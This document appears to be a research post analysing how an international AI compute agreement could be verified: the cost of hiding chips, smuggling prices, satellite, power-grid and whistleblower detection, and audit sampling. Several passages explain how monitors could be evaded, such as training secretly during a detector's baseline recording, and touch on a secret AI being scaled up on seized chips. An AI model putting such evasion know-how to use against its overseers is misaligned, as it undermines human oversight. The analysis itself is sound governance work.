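The graded lie in this model depends on the assumption that each additional unit costs more to hide than the one before. Kartik calls a similar assumption "substantive but natural". It would hold, for example, if the chance of detection were fixed and penalties rose more than in proportion to the lie. The cost of concealment itself might also rise this way. A state would presumably use its best hiding places first, such as a military base with spare power. To hide more, it would have to build new sites, find more chips outside the records and recruit people it trusts less.

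Perez-Richet and Skreta assume something closer to the opposite, that one large falsification costs no more than two smaller ones that add up to it. The quadratic cost doesn't fit this assumption. At a = 2, hiding two units at once costs 4, while hiding one unit twice costs 2. One of their examples is the defeat device, software that lowers a car's emissions only during tests. It probably costs about as much to write for a car slightly over the limit as for one far over it. Similarly, a trick that disguises a training run as customer queries at one declared data centre might work at twenty.

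If hiding has economies of scale, a higher price raises the size a programme must reach to be worth hiding, but it doesn't shrink programmes above that size. Suppose each unit is still worth 4 but hiding x units costs 8√x. Hiding one unit costs 8, which is more than it is worth. Four units break even, and nine are worth 36 and cost 24 to hide. Each unit beyond four adds to the profit, so a state that can get more than four hides as many as it can get.

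If the state can get only nine, doubling the price raises the cost to 48 and the state gives up altogether. A smaller increase, say to 30, would not reduce the lie at all. Limits on supply would also matter more, because a state that could secretly obtain only three units would not try even at the original price.

Falsifying accounts of declared chips seems more likely to have economies of scale than hiding facilities. For a hidden facility, the cost per chip may fall at first, as the same guards and front companies serve more chips, and then rise as the site becomes conspicuous. A state facing such costs would hide either nothing or a substantial amount. A fixed cost or a minimum useful size would lead to much the same result, so verifiers have good reason to concentrate on large violations.

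The best kind of test also depends on how the cost of lying grows with the size of the lie. *Score-based mechanisms* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2024, preliminary draft) compares costs proportional to the size of the lie with quadratic costs. With proportional costs, the best scheme has every applicant who deserves approval submit the highest possible score, while everyone else reports truthfully. With quadratic costs, the submitted scores rise gradually with the true ones.

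### Setting the limit below the danger point

Suppose compute becomes dangerous above 10 units and a state will hide 2 units on top of whatever it declares. Under a treaty limit of 10, the state could then have 12 in total. To keep the total at 10, negotiators would have to set the limit at 8. If hiding became expensive enough that the state hid only 1 unit, they could set the limit at 9.

In *Test Design under Falsification*, Perez-Richet and Skreta prove a related result: an examiner who wants to approve only those who meet some baseline does best by setting a stricter standard. Suppose a treaty is meant to approve only states with at most 10 units of compute, which it considers safe. If approval is worth 4 to any state and each unit of understatement costs 2, no state will understate its compute by more than 2 units. The treaty can therefore set the limit at 8. A state with 9 units will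 understate by one and pass, but a state with more than 10 would have to spend more on understatement than approval is worth. As a result, only the safe states are approved, and all of them are.

This works only if falsification is expensive. If each unit of understatement cost 0.2, a state would be willing to understate by up to 20 units, so one with 15 could pass even under a limit of zero. Perez-Richet and Skreta find that the examiner then has to approve some applicants who fall short of the baseline. At still lower costs, the examiner must also reject some who meet it.

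When falsification is expensive enough for the margin to work fully, the examiner already makes every decision correctly, so a further increase in cost benefits the applicant but not the examiner. In the example, raising the cost from 2 to 4 per unit would allow a limit of 9. Honest states therefore have their own reason to want lying to be expensive, because they can then keep more of their compute.

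Copying this scheme into a treaty would be a serious problem because it relies on harmless states lying. The state with 9 units is safe, but a rival that discovered the undeclared unit would see a breach. In practice, honest states would probably have to stay at 8 and accept the loss. A stricter limit may also make cheating more attractive, since a hidden unit gives a bigger lead when everyone else has less. If lowering the limit to 8 raised v from 4 to 5 in the quadratic model with a = 2, the state would hide 2.5 units, for a total of 10.5, so the margin would have to be wider still.

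A margin below the limit on declared compute helps when a state combines hidden chips with declared ones, or misuses the declared ones. It does little against a secret programme that runs entirely on hidden chips. Guarding against that requires a margin between the compute a state may keep unmonitored and the smallest amount that would make a secret programme useful. Scher and colleagues propose a cap of 16 H100-equivalents, which leaves a wide margin because so few chips would take years to complete a training run large enough to break the ban.

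In the example with a limit of 8, every state with between 8 and 10 units declares exactly 8, so inspectors might check declarations at the limit more often. *Allocating Resources under Strategic Misrepresentation* (2026) finds that when applicants compete for limited resources, the best rule includes some randomness near the cut-off. That result depends on the competition between applicants, so it doesn't carry over directly to a treaty. Random checks near the limit would still make it riskier to understate by just enough to pass.

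Inspectors who can detect how much a state has falsified its declaration can also give it less weight the more tampering they find, instead of treating it as either valid or invalid. Perez-Richet and Skreta show that this improves a test most when falsification is cheap. If falsification costs nothing, a test can provide useful information only if inspectors can detect the extent of it.

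## What would hiding a large AI programme cost?

AI chip smuggling into China gives some idea of what it costs to obtain compute when another government is trying to block access to it. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese buyers have paid middlemen to get them anyway. The middlemen's prices are the closest thing to market data on concealment cost (k), which is everything a state spends or gives up to hide a programme, apart from punishment if caught.

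Only the extra cost of secrecy counts towards k. A state would have to pay for chips and electricity even if it ran the same programme openly, so those costs reduce its gain from cheating (G) instead.

### What smugglers charge

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's.

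Nobody can observe the total amount of smuggled compute, so Epoch AI estimates it in two ways. The first method starts from public allegations, which add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and scales them up on the assumption that investigators detect about a quarter of the smuggled compute. This gives a median of 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by what each might sell in a year, which gives a median of 700,000. Both estimates rest on guesses. The detection rate in the first, for example, is based partly on evidence about tax evasion and corporate fraud.

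Two cases also make up almost nine-tenths of the alleged total, and the evidence for one of them has since weakened. Nvidia could not find about 50,000 chips that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had bought, but later said that it had identified "substantially" all of them, according to Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* Megaspeed denies smuggling. However, Grunewald also describes a newer allegation that a single broker helped move about 240,000 banned chips into China, in shipments worth at least $7.5 billion. Customs records also suggest smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. A total in the hundreds of thousands of chips is therefore plausible, even if some of the cases turn out to be wrong.

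Prices are easier to estimate. In the two largest cases, the servers' value works out at $15,000 to $18,000 per H100-equivalent at the manufacturer's price. Epoch AI estimates that resale prices can reach 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's. In mid-2025, $1 billion bought about 44,000 H100-equivalents on the Chinese grey market, mostly in newer chips, or about $23,000 per H100-equivalent. A Chinese appliance company ordered 2,400 chips for $120 million, or $50,000 per chip.

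These mark-ups could understate the cost of hiding chips under an agreement. Selling the banned chips is legal inside China, so smugglers have only had to evade one of the two governments, whereas an agreement would put inspectors from both sides into the chip factories. But the mark-ups could also overstate the cost, because buyers pay partly for scarcity, and because a state could avoid paying smugglers by keeping back chips it already owned when the agreement began.

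### Lost income, second sites and silent staff

A state that sets aside its own chips for a secret programme gives up the income they would have earned. Suppose compute rents for $2 per H100-equivalent per hour and customers use it 70% of the time. Then 100,000 H100-equivalents would bring in about $1.2 billion a year, or about $6 billion over five years if rents held steady, though they would probably fall as the chips aged. Buying the same capacity from smugglers at $50,000 per H100-equivalent would cost $5 billion. The state bears only one of these costs for any given chip, so adding them would count the chips twice.

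A secret programme also needs somewhere to put its chips. If it stays away from the declared data centres, it has to pay for its own power lines, cooling and maintenance crews, which those centres already have.

Spreading chips across distant sites to hide them can also make them less productive, because chips constantly exchange results during training, and this is much slower between sites than inside one building. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that the largest successful decentralised training run so far has reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model, even though it used proper AI chips. A government could probably do better. But if dispersal reduced a programme's useful output by a fifth, the programme would need 25% more chips to do the same work.

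The effects of secrecy among staff are harder to measure in dollars. Researchers are harder to recruit if they can't publish, change jobs or talk to colleagues elsewhere, and teams that can't talk to each other repeat each other's mistakes. Each new recruit is also one more person who could reveal the programme. A state can pay people more to accept these conditions, but they will still miss ideas they would have picked up in ordinary conversation.

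### A budget for 100,000 H100-equivalents

An H100 draws about 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the server, network and cooling, so a cluster of 100,000 needs about 130 megawatts, somewhat more than Koopmanschap and Barten's ratio implies. The table compares what such a cluster might cost over five years in the open and in secret.

| Item | In the open | In secret | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
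| Chips, installed in servers | $1.7 billion | $5.0 billion | $17,000 and $50,000 per H100-equivalent |
| Building, power supply and cooling | $1.6 billion | $3.1 billion | $12 million per megawatt, doubled for secrecy |
| Electricity | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | 8 cents per kilowatt-hour |
| Staff | $1.0 billion | $2.0 billion | 1,000 people at $200,000 a year, doubled for secrecy |
| Total | $4.8 billion | $10.6 billion | |

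Only the chip prices come from actual cases. The construction figure is a rough price for commercial data centres, and the doubling for secrecy is a guess. The secret column uses the highest smuggling price, so it is more likely to overstate the cost of the chips than understate it.

On these numbers the programme costs about $2.1 billion a year, and concealment accounts for a little more than half of that. China spends very roughly $300 billion a year on its military and the United States about $1 trillion, so the programme would take 0.7% of Chinese military spending or 0.2% of American. Even if secrecy made everything ten times as expensive as it would be in the open, the programme would cost $9.6 billion a year, about 3% of China's military spending.

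Some evidence suggests that this many chips would be available, at least without an agreement. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for export-controlled chips. The sellers' claims implied a total stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, although CNAS considers the data patchy and probably unreliable.

A smaller state would find the programme harder to afford. Iran's military budget is about $8 billion a year, so the programme would take more than a quarter of it for five years, and the chips and buildings alone would use up a full year's budget at the start. Power would also be a problem. Grunewald points out that the $2.5 billion of servers that reportedly went to one Bangkok firm would have needed over 100 megawatts, while Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts of data-centre capacity in total. In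 a country of that size, a secret 130-megawatt cluster would be one of the largest data centres, which would make it hard to overlook.

The cost would start to matter to a great power only at a much larger scale. At the same prices, three million H100-equivalents would cost about $64 billion a year, a fifth of China's military spending, and would draw nearly four gigawatts. A state would probably run out of chips it could obtain unnoticed before it reached that scale.

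### How far behind would a hidden programme fall?

A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents is small by industry standards. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. The cluster would equal less than five days of those shipments. If progress in AI depends on compute, secrecy slows the progress of a state that can hide only this much.

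*Plan A*, a proposal by a group of forecasters, describes a deal between the United States and China that would move almost all AI chips into data centres that both sides can audit. A supplement to the plan estimates how much compute a cheat could hide, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who contributed some of the plan's text, summarises the results. Most chips sit in data centres too big to hide, and auditors could trace most of the others through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The forecasters estimate that this would account for 98.5% of existing chips. They calculate that if China hid the remaining 1.5% of its compute and used it to train the most dangerous military AI it could, it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

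Smuggling is a reason to doubt the 98.5%, because a seller's records lead only to the first buyer, and smuggled chips are ones the first buyer passed on to someone else. If Epoch AI is right that about a third of China's compute was smuggled, customer records would leave much more than 1.5% unexplained. Many of these chips are presumably in large commercial data centres, where auditors could find them without records. Smuggled chips will also matter less as the world's total grows. The plan's scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, and the 660,000 smuggled ones would be a third of one percent of that.

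In the scenario branch where China cheats, the covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The forecasters think others would very likely discover a project of this size, though they are less sure of it without future tools such as reliable lie detectors. They have limited confidence in the whole analysis. AI 2040 co-author Thomas Larsen writes in a follow-up that many members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and that they still have "substantial uncertainty".

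How far hiding would set a programme back depends heavily on how much losing compute slows progress. Larsen's best guess is that a tenfold cut in research compute would make an AI-driven takeoff, the period in which AI systems speed up AI research itself, about six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. This compares two projects at the same level of capability, one that keeps its compute constant and one that loses 90% of it.

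In the model behind this estimate, a project uses compute to run experiments, run AI researchers and train its final models, and the cut reduces all three equally. Capability depends on all the training compute the project has ever used, with each FLOP weighted by the quality of the software at the time. Immediately after the cut, the project adds training compute at a tenth of the old rate, so progress is ten times slower. Progress then partly recovers because the software keeps improving, so each new FLOP contributes more than earlier ones. The recovery is incomplete because the software also improves more slowly with fewer experiments.

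The long-run slowdown in this model is

slowdown = (R × 10^β)^(1/(1 + β))

where R is the factor by which research effort falls and β measures how quickly further software improvements get harder to find. If they hardly get harder at all, β is close to zero and the slowdown is simply R. If they get harder very quickly, the slowdown approaches the full factor of ten. With R = 3.6 and β = 1, for example, it is the square root of 36, which is 6. Larsen says that most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast software is improving today.

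The same formula gives a rough check on the claim that a cheat would need more than a decade. Suppose an open company with 20 million H100-equivalents could get through the takeoff in one year. If every tenfold cut in compute slows progress sixfold, a hidden project with 500,000, a fortieth as many, would progress about eighteen times more slowly and need about 18 years. The ends of the 80% interval give 7 and 28 years. The 20 million is invented, and the calculation extrapolates well beyond the tenfold cut the estimate was made for, but the result is consistent with "more than a decade".

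Hidden chips also wear out. If most fail after about five years, a project that needs 18 years would have to replace its whole stock several times, from a supply that both governments are now watching. It would have to spend more than three times the five-year budget. A great power could still afford that if it could find the chips.

### Could a small programme still be dangerous?

All these delays depend on the hidden project having to make its own progress. Under *Plan A* it wouldn't have to make all of it, because the plan requires AI research to be public, so the project could read about every new algorithm and use it at once. To limit this, the forecasters want legal progress to come mainly from more compute, which a hidden project cannot copy. Some new methods would still help both legal and hidden projects.

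Theft would be worse, because a state that stole the weights of a leading model would skip the training and need only enough chips to run it. In the plan's scenario, the two powers resume building stronger models in January 2030, once they are confident in their protections against theft. In his follow-up to AI 2040, Larsen lists as an open question whether anyone could tell early on that weight theft is preventable. He also wants better ways to limit how much a project can gain through distillation, which could bring some of the same benefit without theft.

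A hidden project may not need to match the frontier. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that a state's total compute matters less than whether it can concentrate enough of it in one project. It put leading American training runs at about 100,000 GPUs, the same number as in the budget above. Frontier projects have grown since, but a cluster of that size is still as capable as it was then.

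How dangerous a hidden programme would be depends on what other states are allowed to have. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 40% of nominal speed could, in a hundred days, train a single model with 350 times the compute permitted under the cap proposed by Scher and colleagues. Its owner would be far ahead of every state that complied. The conclusion that secrecy mainly makes a great power's programme smaller and slower is therefore most accurate when the legal frontier is high and keeps advancing. Under a strict and lasting cap, even a slow hidden programme can win, because the states that comply are not advancing.

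Abundant legal compute also creates a risk. Larsen reports Tom Davidson's criticism that the plan's large stock of monitored chips is "dry tinder", because a state could quickly redirect them if the rules broke down. If a small secret project produced an AI better than anyone else's, its government could expel the inspectors and run copies of that AI on the declared chips, reaching within days a scale it had been unable to hide. In a world with few chips and few robots, the state would have much less to seize. Unless its AI could do decisive damage through software alone, it would have to build factories and weapons before it could make full use of its lead, and others would probably notice the construction.

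## How likely is a false account to be detected?

A great power can afford to hide 100,000 H100-equivalents, so cost alone is unlikely to stop it, but the risk of detection might. The detection probability (p) is the chance that others find the programme while they can still respond. Raising p requires guarding against both hidden facilities and false accounts of declared ones. Lifland's *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026) argues that audits of AI companies must also guard against both.

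### Searching for a hidden facility

Searchers can start from the chips or from the buildings. For the chips, Koopmanschap and Barten use data from Epoch AI on about 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them. It attributes 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China and the rest to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. That number is a rough ceiling on the size of a hidden cluster. The secret programme costed in the previous section needs only about a tenth as many chips, so the ceiling isn't very reassuring.

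An owner's name also doesn't reveal where the chips are. The facilities Epoch AI has located hold only 15% of the 20.2 million. It was looking for large sites, so a more thorough search would find more. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its researchers find candidate sites through news reports and satellite images, then estimate each site's power and number of chips from the images and from any permits and company disclosures. A secret programme would leave fewer such documents.

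Estimates are uncertain even for well-known sites. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lowered the figure for Huawei's Horinger data centre from 89,000 to 81,000 H100-equivalents. The difference of 8,000 is almost the capacity of a 10-megawatt site.

Satellites can find buildings without anyone's permission. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, are mostly detectable if nobody is trying to hide them. Their cooling equipment makes them recognisable. A 10-megawatt site fits into a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling equipment normally found on much larger buildings. Only 3% of American commercial buildings under about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones.

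Data centres below 10 megawatts are much harder to detect. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents uses the same sort of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 has no distinctive outward feature. In the one test that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, a program that looks for data centres in satellite images recognised every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones.

Four sites are a very small sample. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold rests on this single piece of open research, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller facilities. The threshold could also be too low, because nobody had concealed the four sites. They cannot rule out that a state could deliberately hide a facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think 100,000 would be difficult to conceal. They also leave out legal and commercial obstacles, and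 how two rival governments would check each other's enforcement.

So the best public analysis gives no value of p for the sizes that matter most, since 10,000 H100s are already enough for a serious violation of a strict cap.

### What electricity records add

Small sites are easier to find with access to electricity records. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that even 16 H100s, the most that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored, draw about 26 kilowatts including cooling. This is as much as 20 American households use, which practically rules out hiding the chips in an ordinary home. At a business address, a cluster with its own meter would stand out because it uses the same amount of power day and night.

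The usual measure of how steadily a building draws power is its load factor, which is average demand divided by peak demand. It is about 0.5 for a typical business and close to 1 for a cluster that runs continuously. Parshall measured 796 buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts and found a typical monthly load factor above 0.9 in only 6. If that rate held for all of the roughly 492,000 American buildings of that size, inspectors would have about 3,700 to visit. A simulation of the national building stock suggests they would have fewer than ten. The true number could be anywhere in between, because the measured buildings aren't a representative sample and the lower figure is only simulated, but even 3,700 visits would be feasible.

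Utilities already do something similar. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year. Parshall estimates that each site drew about as much power as a 16-chip cluster. The utility compared the electricity flowing into local lines with the amount its customers' meters recorded, and used the gaps to locate the theft. It eventually cut the losses by more than 80%.

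Records alone cannot show whether an account is false when a cluster shares a meter with a much larger user, so inspectors have to visit sites. In many of Parshall's scenarios, achieving a 95% chance of finding at least one site of a hidden network would take roughly as many visits as American workplace-safety inspectors already make, about 30,000 a year.

Inspectors need fewer visits to detect a network of many hidden sites than a single one, because each site gives them another chance. Suppose 100 hidden sites are scattered among 100,000 candidates. If inspectors visit 3,000 at random, each hidden site has a 97% chance of escaping, but the chance that all 100 escape is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. To have the same 95% chance of finding a single hidden site, they would have to visit 95,000 candidates. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* points out that evidence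 at one site can lead inspectors to the others, so one discovery may be enough to expose the network.

Few places could hide a programme concentrated at one site. Parshall calculates that a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP within two years would take about 20,000 H100s, which draw 32 megawatts. Only about fifty American industrial sites use enough electricity to mask that load, so inspectors could visit every one.

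These results cover the United States, and mainly private groups hiding from a government that wants to find them. If the government is cheating, it may control the utility that keeps the records. A rival would then need its own access to the meters, or some way to confirm that the data are genuine. Parshall also leaves off-grid power for later work. Grid monitoring therefore does much more to stop a company from cheating without its government's knowledge than to expose a state programme.

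### Following chips and asking people

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips rather than relying on a search for secret data centres. Chips pass through a narrow supply chain and are what the agreement is meant to control. Better methods of distributed training also make searching for a single large building less reliable. Inspectors could count chips at the factory or when a state declares them, then use cameras and further visits to check that they are not moved. Koopmanschap and Barten note that if no new chips can escape this system, the search has to cover only chips that existed when the agreement began.

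Restricted chips are diverted from today's supply chain, but the diversion leaves traces. C4ADS, a Washington research organisation that investigates illicit networks, followed some of these traces in *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026). It combined Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers to identify three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach China, and the ownership structure behind a company that had imported $4.6 billion worth of chips. Governments with legal powers should be able to learn more than outsiders working from documents. But such investigations mostly reveal diversion, often long after the chips have arrived, and a verifier still has to find out where the chips are running.

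Some people may know that an account is false. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification. The three technical layers are security features inside chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and intelligence work. A search for hidden facilities depends heavily on these last three, because a sensor on a declared chip can't detect an undeclared one. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and open sources as less robust supplements.

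If a secret programme employs 1,000 people, and each independently has a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of reporting it, the chance that at least one does so is 63% in the first year and over 99% within five years. If each person's chance is 1 in 10,000, the figures drop to 10% and 39%. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth. Baker and colleagues say only that the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes is unclear, because it depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are.

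Rewards could make reporting more likely. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites the American securities regulator, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher also suggests guaranteeing asylum to informants and their families. Money and asylum matter more for a state programme than for a company, since an informant may have to leave the country for good.

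A tip is also more useful if inspectors can act on it. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member state demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, which has no right to refuse, but no state has ever used this power.

Human sources may become less useful as AI takes over more of the research, because a programme with fewer researchers has fewer potential informants. Some violations are also too small for any of these methods to detect. Scher knows of no way to reliably find every cluster of 8 H100s in the world, yet researchers used less than that to develop about half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3.

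### How much does a clean search prove?

When a search finds nothing, either there is nothing to find or the search has missed it. Bayes' rule gives the probability of the second. Let s be the rival's suspicion before the searches, and m the chance that a real programme would get through all of them. If the searches never raise false alarms, the suspicion that remains is

s × m / (s × m + 1 − s)

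Suppose a rival initially thinks there is a 10% chance of a secret programme and tries six methods to find it: satellites, power records, supply-chain tracing, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. Each method misses half of all real programmes. If the methods fail independently, a programme has a (1/2)⁶, or 1 in 64, chance of evading all six. If all six find nothing, the rival's estimate should therefore fall from 10% to 0.17%.

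Now suppose that one programme in five is so well hidden that it escapes every method, and that each method misses half of the rest. The chance of escaping all six is then 0.2 + 0.8/64, or about 21%. The remaining suspicion is 2.3%, more than thirteen times as high.

| Clean searches | Suspicion if the methods fail independently | Suspicion if one programme in five escapes them all |
|---|---|---|
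| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 5.3% | 6.3% |
| 2 | 2.7% | 4.3% |
| 3 | 1.4% | 3.2% |
| 6 | 0.17% | 2.3% |
| Unlimited | Approaches 0 | Never below 2.2% |

The right-hand column seems more realistic. A small site is hard to pick out in both satellite images and power records because it resembles an ordinary building. Staff who are too loyal or too frightened to report a programme will probably also lie about it in an interview. Baker and colleagues have better grounds for calling their layers largely independent when the layers are very different, such as a security feature inside a chip and a whistleblower.

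Adding a different kind of search therefore helps more than repeating the old ones. In the example, further searches that miss the same fifth of programmes would lower the suspicion only from 2.3% to 2.2%, however many were added. One new method that catches half of what the first six miss would lower it to 1.2%.

The result also depends on how suspicious the rival was to begin with. Suppose it starts out thinking there is a 50% chance of a secret programme. Six independent clean searches would lower that estimate to 1.5%, but only to 17.5% if one secret programme in five escapes them all. A rival this distrustful would still see about a one-in-six chance that it is being cheated, on evidence that would satisfy a fairly trusting state.

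A discovery also counts towards p only if it comes early enough. Searchers with a 5% chance each month of finding a programme have a 16% chance of finding it during a hundred-day training run, 46% within a year and 71% within two years. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* warns that once AI is rapidly improving itself, even a few days' delay could be too long. A slow method, such as tracing chips through customs records, may therefore be likely to expose a programme eventually but add little to p.

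### What false alarms cost

Honest states will sometimes look guilty, which the analysis so far has ignored. Using more methods makes such false alarms more likely. If each of the six methods has a 10% chance per year of raising a false alarm, and the alarms are independent, the chance of at least one in a given year is 47%.

A rival could wait for two alarms before it accuses a state. An honest state would then be accused in only 11% of years, but if each method catches half of real programmes, the chance of catching a real programme would fall from 98% to 89%. No rule eliminates both false accusations and missed programmes, so the parties have to decide how many false accusations they will accept for each real programme they catch.

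The number of innocent sites makes a hidden facility harder to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, which is probably an undercount, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Cryptocurrency mines and some factories also draw steady power around the clock. Suppose one hidden facility sits among 1,000 innocent sites, and a screening method flags 90% of hidden facilities and 5% of innocent sites. It will flag about 50 innocent sites, so a flagged site has less than a 2% chance of being the hidden facility. With 20,000 innocent sites, the chance is below 0.1%.

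Such a screen is still useful for deciding where to send inspectors, but its results alone do not justify accusing a state. Every wasted visit also raises an honest state's compliance costs.

Governments have bargained over the chance of detection before. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) recounts the talks of early 1963 on a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so only an on-site inspection could settle some cases. Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. Daley stresses that both figures were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept, not technical findings. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

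### Checking what declared chips do

At a declared facility, inspectors already know where the chips are and have to find out whether the owner's account of how they are used is true. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes one method, compute accounting, in which a data centre would keep a register of everything its chips do, let a verifier confirm that the entries are correct, and then show that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation.

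A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours available in 30 days. If its verified jobs add up to 6.8 million, 0.4 million remain unexplained. At 40% of nominal speed, those could perform about 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, a little over half of the 10²⁴ that Scher and colleagues would allow for one training run. One month's gap is therefore too small for a violation, but two months' gaps together are large enough. The verifier has to keep a running total or check that chips listed as idle are idle. Power sensors can help with that check, because a chip draws more power when it is working.

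The verifier doesn't have to examine every entry. It can pick some at random and run parts of those jobs again in a data centre that both sides trust, to see whether they produce the recorded results. If a fraction f of the entries is false and each check recognises a false entry, n random checks catch at least one with a probability of

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of the jobs in a log are false, 300 random checks have about a 95% chance of catching at least one, whether the log has 100,000 entries or 100 million. Checking a huge data centre therefore needn't cost much more than checking a small one. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, describes a system that could be fitted to existing data centres and that keeps costs low by checking only a sample of records. The operator must commit to its records before it learns which ones the verifier will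 choose.

The 95% figure assumes that the checks are perfect. If a check detects a false entry only half the time, 300 checks have a 78% chance of catching one, and the verifier needs about 600 to get back to 95%. Checks can also flag honest entries as false, because the same AI job doesn't always give exactly the same result twice. Baker and colleagues list controlling this variation among the problems that still need research. If checks wrongly flag one honest entry in a thousand, a verifier who runs 300 of them will falsely accuse an honest operator about a quarter of the time.

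The chance of detection also depends on how the verifier draws the sample. A forbidden training run might use 1% of a site's compute but appear as only one of 100,000 jobs. If every job is equally likely to be selected, 300 checks have a 0.3% chance of including the forbidden run. That chance rises to 95% if the verifier selects jobs in proportion to the compute they use.

An absolute cap is harder to enforce than a limit on the share of false entries. A site with a million H100-equivalents running at 40% of nominal speed performs about 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP a year. One run of 10²⁴ FLOP is 0.008% of that, so a 95% chance of catching it would take about 38,000 perfect checks, compared with about 300 if 1% of entries were false. That many checks may be feasible if software does most of the checking.

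### Watching the chips at work

Sensors could catch some violations as they happen. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* judged it difficult to tell what a chip is doing from outside measurements such as power use, at least when a state is trying to mislead the observer. A recent experiment gives some reason to be more optimistic. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the electric current drawn by a GPU over 23.4 hours, during which it was idle, training a model or running one. A program learned what the current looks like during permitted work, which in this experiment meant idling and running models, and raised an alarm at anything else.

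The program flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of recording that contained forbidden training, even when Kimpson disguised the training in five ways. In a continuous test it detected all 188 episodes of forbidden training mixed in with permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds. It had been given no examples of forbidden training beforehand, which is encouraging because real inspectors won't know in advance what a cheat will try.

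It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. If each of 10,000 separately monitored chips produced false alarms at that rate, inspectors would get about 27,000 a day. One alarm is too few to estimate the rate reliably, and inspectors could ignore isolated alarms, since a large training run should trigger alarms on many chips at the same time. Finding out how well that would work would require a test on a full cluster.

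A more serious weakness is that the program learns from a recording of permitted work. If the operator's chips are secretly training during that recording, the program can later fail to detect training, with no sign that anything is wrong. Kimpson's high detection rates apply only if inspectors supervise the recording closely enough to rule this out.

### A six per cent error

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, try to estimate how accurate an audit of a whole AI company could be. They propose slowing AI development by limiting the share of compute that companies spend on making AI more capable. Each company would log all its workloads, including details such as who ran them, on which chips and with what data. It would then classify each workload as capabilities work or something else, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would verify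 the totals. The company would also randomly select, for example, 30 of the projects it had classified as something else, with probability proportional to their compute, and describe them.

By the formula above, a sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including a mislabelled project that uses a tenth of that compute, but only a 26% chance if the project uses a hundredth. Dean and Larsen argue that the basic version of their method is not robust enough, because a real slowdown would put companies under strong pressure to cheat. They also argue that stronger auditing could keep the error at about 6% even under such pressure.

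That figure is an estimate they argue for, not the result of a trial. Larsen and Dean (2026), who present the same proposal on the AI Futures Project's blog, say they published it quickly and are "not very confident in any given detail".

If the 6% is a share of a company's total compute, a company under a 15% cap on capabilities work might really be using 21%. It would still progress much more slowly than the unrestricted company in Dean and Larsen's example, which uses 64%, so the cap would do most of what it was meant to do.

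The same 6 per cent error would be far too large for verifying a ban on large training runs. The smuggling estimates imply that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Six per cent of that is 120,000, more than the hidden cluster costed in the previous section. This comparison may overstate the problem a little, because misreported compute might be scattered over many jobs and sites that could not easily work together. Even so, an audit can be accurate enough to slow a company down but not nearly accurate enough to prove that a state has kept to a strict cap.

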